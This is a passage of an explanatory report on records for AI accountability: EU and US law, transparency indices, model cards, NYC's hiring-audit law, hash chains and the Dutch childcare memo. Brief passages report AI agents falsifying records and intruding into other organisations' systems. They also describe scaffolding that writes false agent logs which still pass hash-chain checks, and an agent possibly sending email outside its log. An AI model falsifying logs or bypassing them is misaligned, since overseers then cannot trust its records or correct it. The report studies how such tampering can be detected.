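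Suppose hiring software rejects an applicant on 10 January 2028. In September she hears that other women with similar experience were also rejected, and she complains. The provider must still keep its records of how it built and tested the system, but the employer may have deleted the log of her rejection in July. An authority could check whether the software tends to disadvantage women, but might be unable to establish what happened in her case.

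Providers and deployers have to keep only the logs "under their control". If the vendor runs the software on its own servers, the employer may have no logs to keep. If the vendor sends each application to a language model run by a third company, that company is usually neither the provider nor the deployer of the hiring system, so these articles do not cover its logs. The vendor would have to obtain them by contract.

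The July regulation made the EU's AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, the office can order companies to keep any data and documents it considers necessary, to give it access to the systems, and to explain them. It can fine companies for supplying incorrect or incomplete information. An order to keep records is most useful early in an investigation, because it cannot restore logs that a company has already deleted.

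Equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights can also see records. Under the amended Article 77, these bodies request the records from the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. That authority must obtain the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary. An equality body investigating the hiring software could therefore read test results that no individual applicant could demand.

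### Information along the supply chain

Article 25 covers cases where the company responsible for a system may not have built most of it. A company can become the provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or using an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. The original provider must then cooperate with the new one. Since July, the article has specified that this cooperation includes, where relevant, documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing.

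The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a single sentence in the terms of sale may be enough. A customer who ignores this term becomes responsible for the system but has no right to see its documentation.

Companies that supply a model, tool or component for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and access they will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Breaches of these duties can now lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The article does not list the logs or test results that the agreement must include, so a small provider still has to negotiate them with a much larger model company. It also gives rights to the provider of the high-risk system, but not to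 the bank or employer that uses the system.

Article 53 gives companies that build on general-purpose models a further source of information, because the provider must write documentation for them that explains the model's capabilities and limitations. The provider must also document the model's training, testing and evaluation for the AI Office and national authorities, which can request these records, and publish a summary of the content used for training. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027.

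The Act sets no retention period for these documents. Under a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission presents as a way to comply, signatories should keep old versions for 10 years after they release the model. An investigator could then compare what a model's provider told customers before and after a failure. Providers of free and open-source models do not have to write the two sets of documents unless their models are among the most capable, which the Act calls models with systemic risk.

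### Reporting an incident

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents. These include deaths and serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A hiring system that unlawfully discriminates could therefore cause a reportable incident without injuring anyone.

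The provider has to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The deadline is 15 days after it learns of the incident, or 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread breach or a serious disruption of infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. A deployer that discovers a serious incident has to tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

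The provider must also investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule preserves the configuration that investigators need to rerun the system, and it does not stop the provider from switching the system off.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over intrusions by their agents into other organisations' systems.

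### What the affected person can obtain

Under Article 86, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most uses in Annex III, and applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It also covers decisions that a member of staff confirmed, if those decisions were based on the system's output.

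The article does not entitle the person to see the log, the technical file or the model's internal workings, and it sets no deadline for the answer. A deployer can explain only what it knows, so the quality of its answer depends on records that Article 12 might not require and that the deployer is allowed to delete after six months.

European data protection law already gives people a narrower right, which applies whether or not the AI Act classes the system as high-risk. When a company makes a significant decision about someone by purely automated means, that person can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone company that refused an Austrian customer a contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that a company must explain the procedure and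 principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how, and that a mathematical formula alone is not enough. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

People can also request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The copy may include some of what was logged, such as debts a credit bureau reported, but not who approved the model or how it performed in tests.

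### Disclosure in court

The duties described so far mainly serve authorities, but the EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives injured people a way to obtain records themselves. The directive, adopted in 2024, updates rules dating from 1985 (European Commission, *Liability for defective products*). It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and, as Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026) note in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*, expressly counts software and AI systems as products.

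Suppose an AI-controlled insulin pump gives a patient an overdose. She has to prove that the pump was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. She does not have to prove that anyone was careless. But the manufacturer has most of the evidence about the software.

She first presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, for example from her hospital notes and the pump's display history. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as test reports, logs and records of software changes. The order must be limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that she and the court can understand, which matters when the evidence is millions of lines of log data.

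If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the pump was defective. The manufacturer can rebut this presumption by proving that the pump was sound, but it will struggle to do that without producing the records it withheld. The court also presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.

The Directive makes it harder for a manufacturer to benefit from having no logs to disclose. Courts also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, and the Directive's recitals give a product without legally required logging as an example. Missing logs trigger this presumption only where another law requires logging, so the vagueness of Article 12 could weaken a claim. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even with full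 disclosure, a court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely.

Time limits could still defeat a claim. A claimant has three years to sue from when she learns, or should have learnt, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The outer limit is usually 10 years after the product went on the market, and 25 years for injuries that appear late. The manufacturer's technical file should last for the usual 10 years, but a log kept for only six months may be gone before she is ready to sue.

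The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, unless the property or data is used only for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination. Its disclosure orders and presumptions are therefore available to a patient harmed by a pump but not to a person wrongly refused a mortgage or a job.

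Under EU equality rules, once a rejected job applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that an applicant has no automatic right to see the employer's records, but that a court may take into account the employer's refusal to disclose anything.

### The abandoned directive on AI liability

In 2022, the European Commission had proposed a broader solution, an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems in fault-based claims, including discrimination claims. If a company disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. Both providers and deployers could have received such an order, so an applicant refused by a bank might have obtained records from the bank as well as from its vendor.

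The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025, according to Touati and colleagues. Stanciuc describes the European Parliament's debate about the withdrawal on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialist group, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. She wants a new liability law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, the centre-right member who led the Parliament's work on the July amendments, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

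Kokalari's argument is somewhat persuasive for AI that causes physical harm, because the Product Liability Directive will cover much of it, but less so for decisions about loans and jobs. The AI Act lets authorities read the technical file and fine the provider, but it gives a refused applicant no compensation and no access to that file. Its main duties for these systems also won't apply for another year.

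### The United States

Recent American laws on advanced AI focus on catastrophic risk and require developers to publish more. The table lists the main duties under state law, alongside a voluntary agreement between companies and the White House.

| Source of the duty | Record, and who writes it | Reader | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, from the largest developers; transparency report for each new frontier model | The public | Since 1 January 2026 |
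| California's SB 53 | Report of a critical safety incident, within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety framework, from large developers | The public | From 1 January 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Report of a safety incident, within 72 hours | The state | From 1 January 2027 |
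| White House accord (voluntary) | Work of outside auditors, whom six companies have agreed to hire | The companies; no public report specified | Auditors by 31 December 2026; minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 |

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also summarise the results of those assessments when they release a new model. A company may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The attorney general can seek penalties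 of up to $1 million for each violation.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it closer to California's. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's, and penalties can reach $3 million for repeated violations.

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that the White House announced the accord's dates on 3 December. The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. An outside auditor could check a company's records against what its staff do, which readers can't do from a published framework alone. But the commitments are voluntary, so a company that missed the deadline would not be breaking a law.

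None of these measures requires a record of an ordinary decision about one person, but older American law does for credit decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender that refuses a consumer's application must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them, whether or not it used AI. It must normally do this within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must also keep the application, the information it used to evaluate it and any written statement of reasons for 25 months, about four times the AI Act's minimum for logs.

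## How complete and how truthful are the records in practice?

American law requires lenders to keep the records of a refused application for 25 months, but it cannot ensure that those records are complete or truthful. Researchers have measured completeness much more often than truthfulness, because anyone can compare a published document with a list of what it should contain, while checking whether a record is true requires other evidence of what happened.

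### What the largest developers publish

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton have scored the developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models) on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses a model's size and architecture. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), covers 13 companies. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before.

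Part of that fall comes from changes in the test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made some indicators stricter, added others, and scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without these four, the average would be about 49. But seven of the nine companies scored in both years also lost points, with Mistral down 37 and Meta down 29. IBM still scored 95 on the stricter indicators, ten points above the best score of 2024.

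The share of approached companies that agreed to submit a report on their own practices also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. For six companies, the researchers gathered the information themselves with help from an AI agent, so they may have missed some disclosures.

Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power used in training, and what happens after release. Six of them, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model itself. Most companies' public documents would therefore be of little help in tracing a bias to the training data. Developers of downloadable models scored better on average, but even they rarely disclose everything. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined included the "data recipe" that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

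A company's score also depends heavily on the list of questions. xAI came joint last in the Stanford index, but *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) placed it among the leaders, with about 80%. The Atlas gives 45% of the marks to safety tests and critical risks, such as help with biological weapons, and only 15% to data. The Stanford index also covers how companies acquire their data and how people use the models. The grading differed too. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models judge documents found by web search and took the majority verdict.

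### Model cards and bills of materials

Smaller developers often share their models on Hugging Face. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed some 32,000 of the platform's model cards and found that developers filled in the training section most consistently and often left out limitations and environmental impact.

Mamirov and colleagues found similar gaps in a sample of 100 cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, test measures and computing needs. About 60% addressed bias and fairness, often superficially. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, so software that searches for one heading would miss most of that information.

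Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, looked for a wider range of information, including what an auditor would need. They drew up 43 requirements, mainly from 26 guidelines on AI ethics, and compared ten model cards against them. All ten cards described the data, the training process or the results. Only one included details of an audit, and none described what the developer had done to make the model auditable or to keep it accurate over time. The sample is small, but five of the cards came from a group praised in earlier studies. The gaps are partly due to the templates, because neither the original model card nor IBM's FactSheet covers measures for auditability.

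The largest measurement concerns AI bills of materials. A bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of what went into a product, which for a model includes its datasets, licence and documentation. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, took the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads and used an existing tool to generate a bill of materials from each model's public page. The tool scores each one out of 100:

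score = P × Σ (fields present ÷ total fields × weight)

The sum runs over five categories, and P lowers the score if important fields are missing. The average score was 54.3.

| Category | Weight | Average share of fields present | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields, such as a serial number | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata, such as the model's purpose | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic information, such as name and licence | 20 | 82% | 16.4 |
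| Model-card content, such as datasets and limitations | 30 | 20% | 5.9 |
| Links to code, papers and other sources | 10 | 68% | 6.8 |
| Total before deductions | 100 | | About 57 |

The 20 points for required fields are poor evidence of what developers documented, because the tool itself can fill in fields such as the serial number or format version. Model-card content, the category an investigator would need most, was the least complete. Only 39% of the records named a dataset. Nearly all had an entry for the model's description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained anything of substance.

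The tool may have missed information that developers wrote in ordinary prose, so their documentation could be somewhat better than these figures indicate. But the study also left out another 2.8 million public models. Few people download these, so their developers have less reason to document them.

### New York City's hiring-audit law

Developers publish most of these documents voluntarily, but New York City's Local Law 144 provides a test of compulsory publication. Since July 2023, employers have needed an independent bias audit, less than a year old, for any automated hiring tool the law covers. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

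The audit calculates an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law does not require employers to act on a low ratio, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024).

According to the same article, researchers found only 19 audits from the law's first six months. In another 2024 study, by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 of the required notices.

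These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if its output is the only factor in a decision, is the most important factor, or overrides conclusions based on other factors. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies make this judgement themselves. A company may conclude that its recruiters give more weight to interviews than to the software and publish nothing, and to an outsider it looks the same as a company that is breaking the law.

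The city's enforcement did little to tell such companies apart. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's auditors called the enforcement "ineffective" and the department's reviews inaccurate. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem, while the auditors identified at least 17, according to a technology supplier's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The department had received two complaints in two years. According to the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI.

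The city has a similar problem with its own software. In August 2026, another state audit found that the city relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026). A spokesperson replied that the city's latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. Without an independent count, nobody can tell whether the report covers most of the tools in use.

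### A complete record can be false

Records can have gaps without anyone having been negligent. *Holding AI to Account* (2022) cites a classic study of a Californian psychiatric clinic in the 1950s. The clinic's patient records were poor material for statistics but worked well enough for the staff, who shared the assumptions needed to read them. An outside investigator does not share those assumptions, so records that work for the people who keep them may still be inadequate for an inquiry.

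Brandes, who devised the ten questions for decision records, separates four properties that people easily confuse when they call a record "good".

| Property | Question | In the mortgage case | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance | Does the record have the required form? | Every field has an entry, and the dates are consistent | Software can check |
| Adequacy | Are the answers specific enough to use? | "Savings cover four months, policy requires six" is adequate; "did not meet policy" is not | Someone has to read it |
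| Fidelity | Is the record true? | The underwriter opened the documents that the record lists | Compare it with evidence from elsewhere |
| Merits | Was the decision right? | The lender had good grounds to refuse this applicant | Judge the rule and the facts |

The large surveys of documentation mostly measure conformance. The count of 211 meaningful descriptions on Hugging Face is a rare measurement of something closer to adequacy, and the result was far worse.

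Brandes tested which defects software can detect in decision records. He wrote three invented records and made 164 copies, each with a single defect. Standard validation, which checks a record against the definition of its format, rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113, whose defects included blank answers and rules that cited missing evidence. It also accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were blank. Three further checks caught the remaining defective copies, but Brandes had designed both the checks and the defects, so this only shows that the checks work as he intended.

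Brandes also built two records to find the limits of all four checks. The first concerned a label in a dataset. Two annotators had voted for the label, and one annotator and an AI model had disagreed, but he described the decision as unanimous. The false record passed every check and read as a full, specific account. Only a comparison with another record, such as the annotation platform's own log, would have exposed it.

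The second record was truthful, but the decision was wrong. The rule covered changes to a clinical trial's main outcome made after patients had begun to enrol. The system applied it to an earlier change because it never compared the date of the change with the date enrolment began. This record also passed every check, but a reader could find the mistake by applying the rule to the dates. This makes a truthful record of a bad decision more useful to an investigator than a false record of one that looks sound.

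Compulsory fields can encourage false entries. In one content-moderation statement that Brandes read, the team explained that it did not know the date of the restricted content. It had entered the date of its decision instead so that the database would accept the statement.

### How record-keeping changes what people write

People behave differently when they know that someone will use a record to judge them. For *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 professionals in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those considered the changes positive. One said employees had become "more careful" when recording orders and customer details.

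But 23 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues making "mass changes" to information before an audit so that it met their performance targets, then reversing the changes afterwards.

The researchers recruited these people online and relied on their own accounts, and most had no more than five years' experience. One story about edited data cannot show how common falsification is, and some of the 23 were describing milder problems, such as staff who struggled with the software. However, 47% of respondents said that their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, which may give staff a motive to distort them. If the mortgage lender appraised underwriters by how many credit reports they opened, the underwriters would have a reason to open reports without reading them. The log would correctly show that they had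 opened the reports but wrongly suggest that they had reviewed them.

AI agents can also falsify records, as Wijk and colleagues found in their August 2026 investigation at OpenAI.

### How a hash chain exposes edits

A common defence against later edits is a hash chain. A hash function, H, turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character produces a different fingerprint, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find another text that has the same one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also covers the one before it:

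hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the entry at position i, hᵢ is its fingerprint, and ∥ means joining two pieces of text.

Suppose the lender's log of the mortgage refusal has five entries, each with an invented code number. Let H multiply the previous fingerprint by 10, add the entry's code, and keep the remainder after division by 97, starting from zero. The first fingerprint is 14 and the second entry's code is 71, so the second fingerprint is the remainder of 10 × 14 + 71 = 211, which is 17. Real hash functions produce far longer fingerprints that are much harder to forge. A manager later changes the third entry to show that the underwriter did open the credit report, which changes the entry's code from 20 to 21.

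| Entry | Code | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. System fetches the credit report | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 2. System returns a score of 71 | 71 | 17 | 17 |
| 3. Underwriter opens the summary but not the credit report | 20, then 21 | 93 | 94 |
| 4. Underwriter confirms the refusal | 6 | 63 | 73 |
| 5. Lender sends the letter | 33 | 81 | 84 |

If the manager changes only the text, an auditor who recalculates the third fingerprint gets 94 instead of the recorded 93 and knows that the log has changed. If the manager also replaces 93 with 94, the mismatch only moves to the fourth entry. But a manager who controls the whole log can recalculate every later fingerprint with the same formula. The chain then ends in 84 and all its links are correct, so the auditor sees nothing wrong. A digital signature does not prevent this if the manager also controls the signing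 key.

The lender can guard against such a rewrite by giving a copy of the last fingerprint, 81, to an outsider on the day it sends the letter. The outsider does not need to see the log. If the log ends in 84 when an auditor examines it months later, it will not match the outsider's copy. This protects only entries made before the outsider receives the fingerprint, so a lender that sends one once a month leaves new entries open to rewriting for up to a month.

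A hash chain cannot reveal an event that never entered the log. Suppose the lender's software does not record which documents an underwriter opens. The log then has four entries, with fingerprints 14, 17, 79 and 47. Every link is correct, and 47 matches the number stored externally. The chain establishes the log's integrity, meaning nobody has changed its entries, but the log is still incomplete.

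*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks logs from AI agent systems by how well they resist tampering, from no protection to digital signatures. Only two of the approaches surveyed kept records that would reveal tampering or had cryptographic protection.

### Why a company's own log cannot prove that nothing is missing

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that a company cannot solve the problem of omissions by better protecting its own log. The paper's example is a firm that says a person approves every email its AI agent sends to outsiders.

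If a firm claims that its agent sent no email without approval, and the agent's log shows only emails A and B, both approved, an auditor who reads nothing else cannot tell whether the claim is true. The log would be identical if the agent had also sent email C without approval and left it out. Signing the log or storing its hash with an outside party would not reveal the omission, because C was never in the log.

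The proof assumes that the firm may omit events but does not invent them, and that independent parties keep accurate records. It also shows that a claim that every email was approved is easier to disprove than to support. One unapproved email disproves it, provided there is a complete list of approvals to check against. To support it, an auditor needs records that would have revealed any unapproved email. Similarly, a mortgage lender's own logs cannot prove that its underwriters open every credit report, though a single session log can disprove it.

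In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered the scaffolding around a coding agent so that it wrote a false log as the agent ran. In 14 runs the scaffolding left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The researchers had also given the log a hash chain, which passed verification in all 28 runs.

Omissions also happen without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one action per reply. If the model sends several, the software rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 ordinary runs, 19 logs looked complete but lacked replies that the software had rejected for this or one other reason.

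Reading logs more carefully does not reliably reveal alterations. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 logs, then showed AI models and people the altered and original logs separately and asked whether each had been altered. One model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

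### Records from independent writers

Dai and colleagues had much more success with a second record, a separate ledger of the messages between the scaffolding and the model, kept where the scaffolding could not alter it. They compared the ledger with the log, counting items missing from the log as omissions and items missing from the ledger as fabrications. The researchers fixed their rules before producing a final set of test logs. The comparison caught 64 of the 66 altered logs and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered ones.

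In this laboratory test, the researchers ran the ledger themselves. A company that keeps both records on its own servers could alter both. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

The credit bureau and the applicant already hold records that are independent of the mortgage lender. The bureau logs every request, and the applicant has copies of her documents. Suppose the bureau's log shows that it supplied 412 reports to the lender in a week, but the lender has decision records for only 409 of them. The lender should find out what happened to the other three applications. It should also look for decision records that cite a report the bureau never supplied.

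Automatic capture also helps, because it records events before anyone has a reason to change them. The session log showed that the underwriter had opened only the summary, but on a form about her own review she might have ticked "credit report checked" out of habit. Automatic records can still be wrong, as the temperature settings in Khatchadourian's logs were.

Timing matters when people write down the reasons for a decision themselves. One of Brandes's checks flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision it describes. This catches late explanations only if the date is genuine, so the date should come from a system that the writer cannot edit.

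Auditors can cross-check records only if they can match the entries in them. Zhao and colleagues describe an email whose log entry lacks the reference number that would link it to an approval, and the approval server has lost its log for that hour. An auditor should report that the evidence is missing rather than that nobody approved the email, which might be false. Keeping a second record creates another store of personal data, so the researchers recommend limiting it to the fields needed to settle the claim.

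Even a successful cross-check may not show what caused a discrepancy. In another of their invented cases, the agent's signed log lists three emails, but the firm's mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The firm could distinguish these possibilities in future by having the gateway record which program sent each message.

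## Why does good documentation not guarantee accountability?

Suppose an auditor cross-checks the mortgage lender's log against the credit bureau's and confirms that the record of how a stranger's car loan led to the refusal is complete and truthful. The applicant still has no mortgage, and the vendor's search still ignores addresses. To change that, somebody has to read the record, understand it, object, and have enough authority to make the lender or the vendor respond.

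### Seeing is not the power to act

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) criticises the assumption that people who can see a system can also understand and govern it. It lists ten limits of transparency. One is that a disclosure may reach only people who have no power to respond, in which case the disclosed conduct continues and the public grows more cynical. Bovens's definition of accountability also requires a forum that can question the actor, and publishing a document does not create one.

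The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a good test of this objection. In the 2010s the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay childcare benefits. The document that matters here is an internal legal memo about a court ruling and CAF-11 Hawaï, a fraud investigation into parents who used one childminding agency. The memo was not about the algorithm that the authority also used to select applications for checking.

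Sandra Palmen, who coordinated professional standards in the authority's benefits department, wrote the memo on 10 March 2017. Two days earlier, the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, had rejected the department's appeal against a ruling that awarded one parent childcare benefit and damages. Palmen concluded that the department had wronged the parents in the case and advised her managers to compensate them.

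*Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het ‘memo-Palmen’* (2021), a report the finance ministry commissioned from the accounting firm PwC, traces what happened next. The department's managers discussed the memo at an away day on 14 March and set up a working group to seek a settlement with the lawyer for some of the parents. The lawyer wanted a single sum for all these clients. The department insisted that parents first hand over evidence, although disputes about evidence had caused many of the earlier problems. The lawyer suspended the talks in June.

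Nobody filed the memo. It had no date, author, addressee or signature, and no manager sent it to the team's secretary. In autumn 2018 internal auditors searched a shared drive by file and folder name for documents about the case and did not find it. It resurfaced inside the ministry in June 2019, when the state secretary asked whether anyone had raised doubts earlier. Officials later left it out of their answers to a journalists' information request and, at first, to a parliamentary inquiry, because it did not meet the criteria for either. Members of parliament obtained it in October 2020, after they found a reference to it in a draft briefing paper.

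Secrecy does not seem to fully explain the delay, because the managers who received the memo had discussed it within four days. Officials also told PwC that its content was already known from the court's ruling and from a report that the National Ombudsman published in August 2017. Pieter Omtzigt, a member of the Tweede Kamer, described the memo in his questions to the State Secretary for Finance, *Vragen van het lid Omtzigt (CDA) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), as official legal advice withheld from almost everyone for two and a half years.

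The government began to move towards compensation in June 2019, more than a year before parliament saw the memo. By then the Council of State had ruled against the authority again, parliament and the press were paying more attention, and an internal review had found the fraud investigation too weak to justify how the department had treated the parents. This supports Ananny and Crawford's point, because for two years people who could have acted had the information and did not settle the matter.

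The memo was still useful to parliament. Once members had it, they could ask who had read the warning and what those people had done about it, and the prime minister promised an independent investigation. For that investigation, PwC interviewed 38 current and former officials and ministers and searched the data of 53, but it was assigned to establish facts and did not judge any individual's conduct. The ministry had told staff that it would not use the findings for disciplinary purposes unless they suggested intent or a crime. Parliament received an unusually detailed account of who knew what, and could question ministers about it, but could not discipline the managers.

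### Ritual and self-protection

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that audits often examine an organisation's system of controls instead of its work. The organisation can then do well in audits by making itself easy to audit. An auditor of the mortgage lender might confirm that every refusal has a full record, a policy reference and an underwriter's signature, all genuine, without checking whether underwriters ever catch a mismatched credit report.

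*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on how companies put AI principles into practice, reports concerns among people in the industry that documentation may become a compliance exercise and stop prompting reflection. Auditors can counter this by testing the work as well as the paperwork, for example by planting files with known errors. Routine also has some value, because vendor staff who fill in a waiver form every time they skip a test will also do so when the skipped test matters.

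An accurate file can also protect the person who wrote it. Officials who withheld the Palmen memo from the parliamentary inquiry could point out that the inquiry had asked for documents that reached the deputy director-general or higher, and the memo had not. In the mortgage case, the head of product recorded her waiver and the reason for it, as the vendor's rules required. If the lender's manual did not tell underwriters to compare addresses, the underwriter also followed procedure.

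This protection is desirable to some extent. People who took reasonable care should be able to prove it, and staff who expect their notes to be used only against them will write fewer. Winecoff and Bogen (2024) suggest in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* that some developers may already avoid describing ethical problems because they do not want to be personally responsible for them, or because the description could cause legal trouble if outsiders saw it.

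A forum can deal with this by judging the procedure as well as the people who followed it. If everyone complied and the lender still used a stranger's debts, the forum should ask who wrote a procedure that didn't require anyone to check the address, and it can use the record of compliance as evidence against them.

### Readers without the skill or the right

Kemper and Kolkman conclude in *Transparent to whom?* that even when an algorithm is open to examination, nobody can hold it accountable without a critical audience, meaning people able and willing to challenge what they read.

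Many readers are not equipped to interpret the documentation. Winecoff and Bogen describe a study in which non-technical staff used documentation to assess a model's risks, and a significant proportion could not correctly identify the model's basic purpose. In another study, non-technical readers struggled with measures of accuracy. Letting people try out the model improved their understanding, as did documents with expandable levels of detail.

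Lawyers, consumer groups and equality bodies could read an AI system's technical file on behalf of a refused applicant if they had the money, the expertise and a right to see the records. Most shareholders similarly rely on auditors, analysts and journalists to check a company's accounts.

A legal right to see documents may not be enough to obtain them. Dutch parents are legally entitled to see their complete files. De Kruif reports in *Memo over niet-verstrekken toeslagenstukken bereikte staatssecretaris Palmen niet* that staff at the benefits agency wrote another internal memo in September 2025. They warned that the agency was not routinely giving parents the documents behind its past findings of intent or gross negligence, and that this was hard to reconcile with administrative law and would not survive an appeal. The ministry replied that officials had considered the memo and found the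 practice lawful. It also said that the memo had never reached the responsible state secretary, by then Sandra Palmen.

### Good reasons to withhold

Some records should not be public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Logs of customers' conversations also contain private information. But a company can give the same reasons to hide something embarrassing, and outsiders cannot tell when it is doing so.

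One answer is to let a trusted reader see the full version and report on what the public is missing. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an example. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. METR read a confidential version of the same report, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under a factor of two and said it might plausibly have passed two overall. From one indicator in that version, METR calculated a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close to two the estimate was.

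METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns an earlier Anthropic report, from February. METR had read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines its review anticipated. A reader who can ask questions and get the text changed is closer to being a forum than one who can only download the report. But members of the public have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot see.

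### The cost of keeping records current

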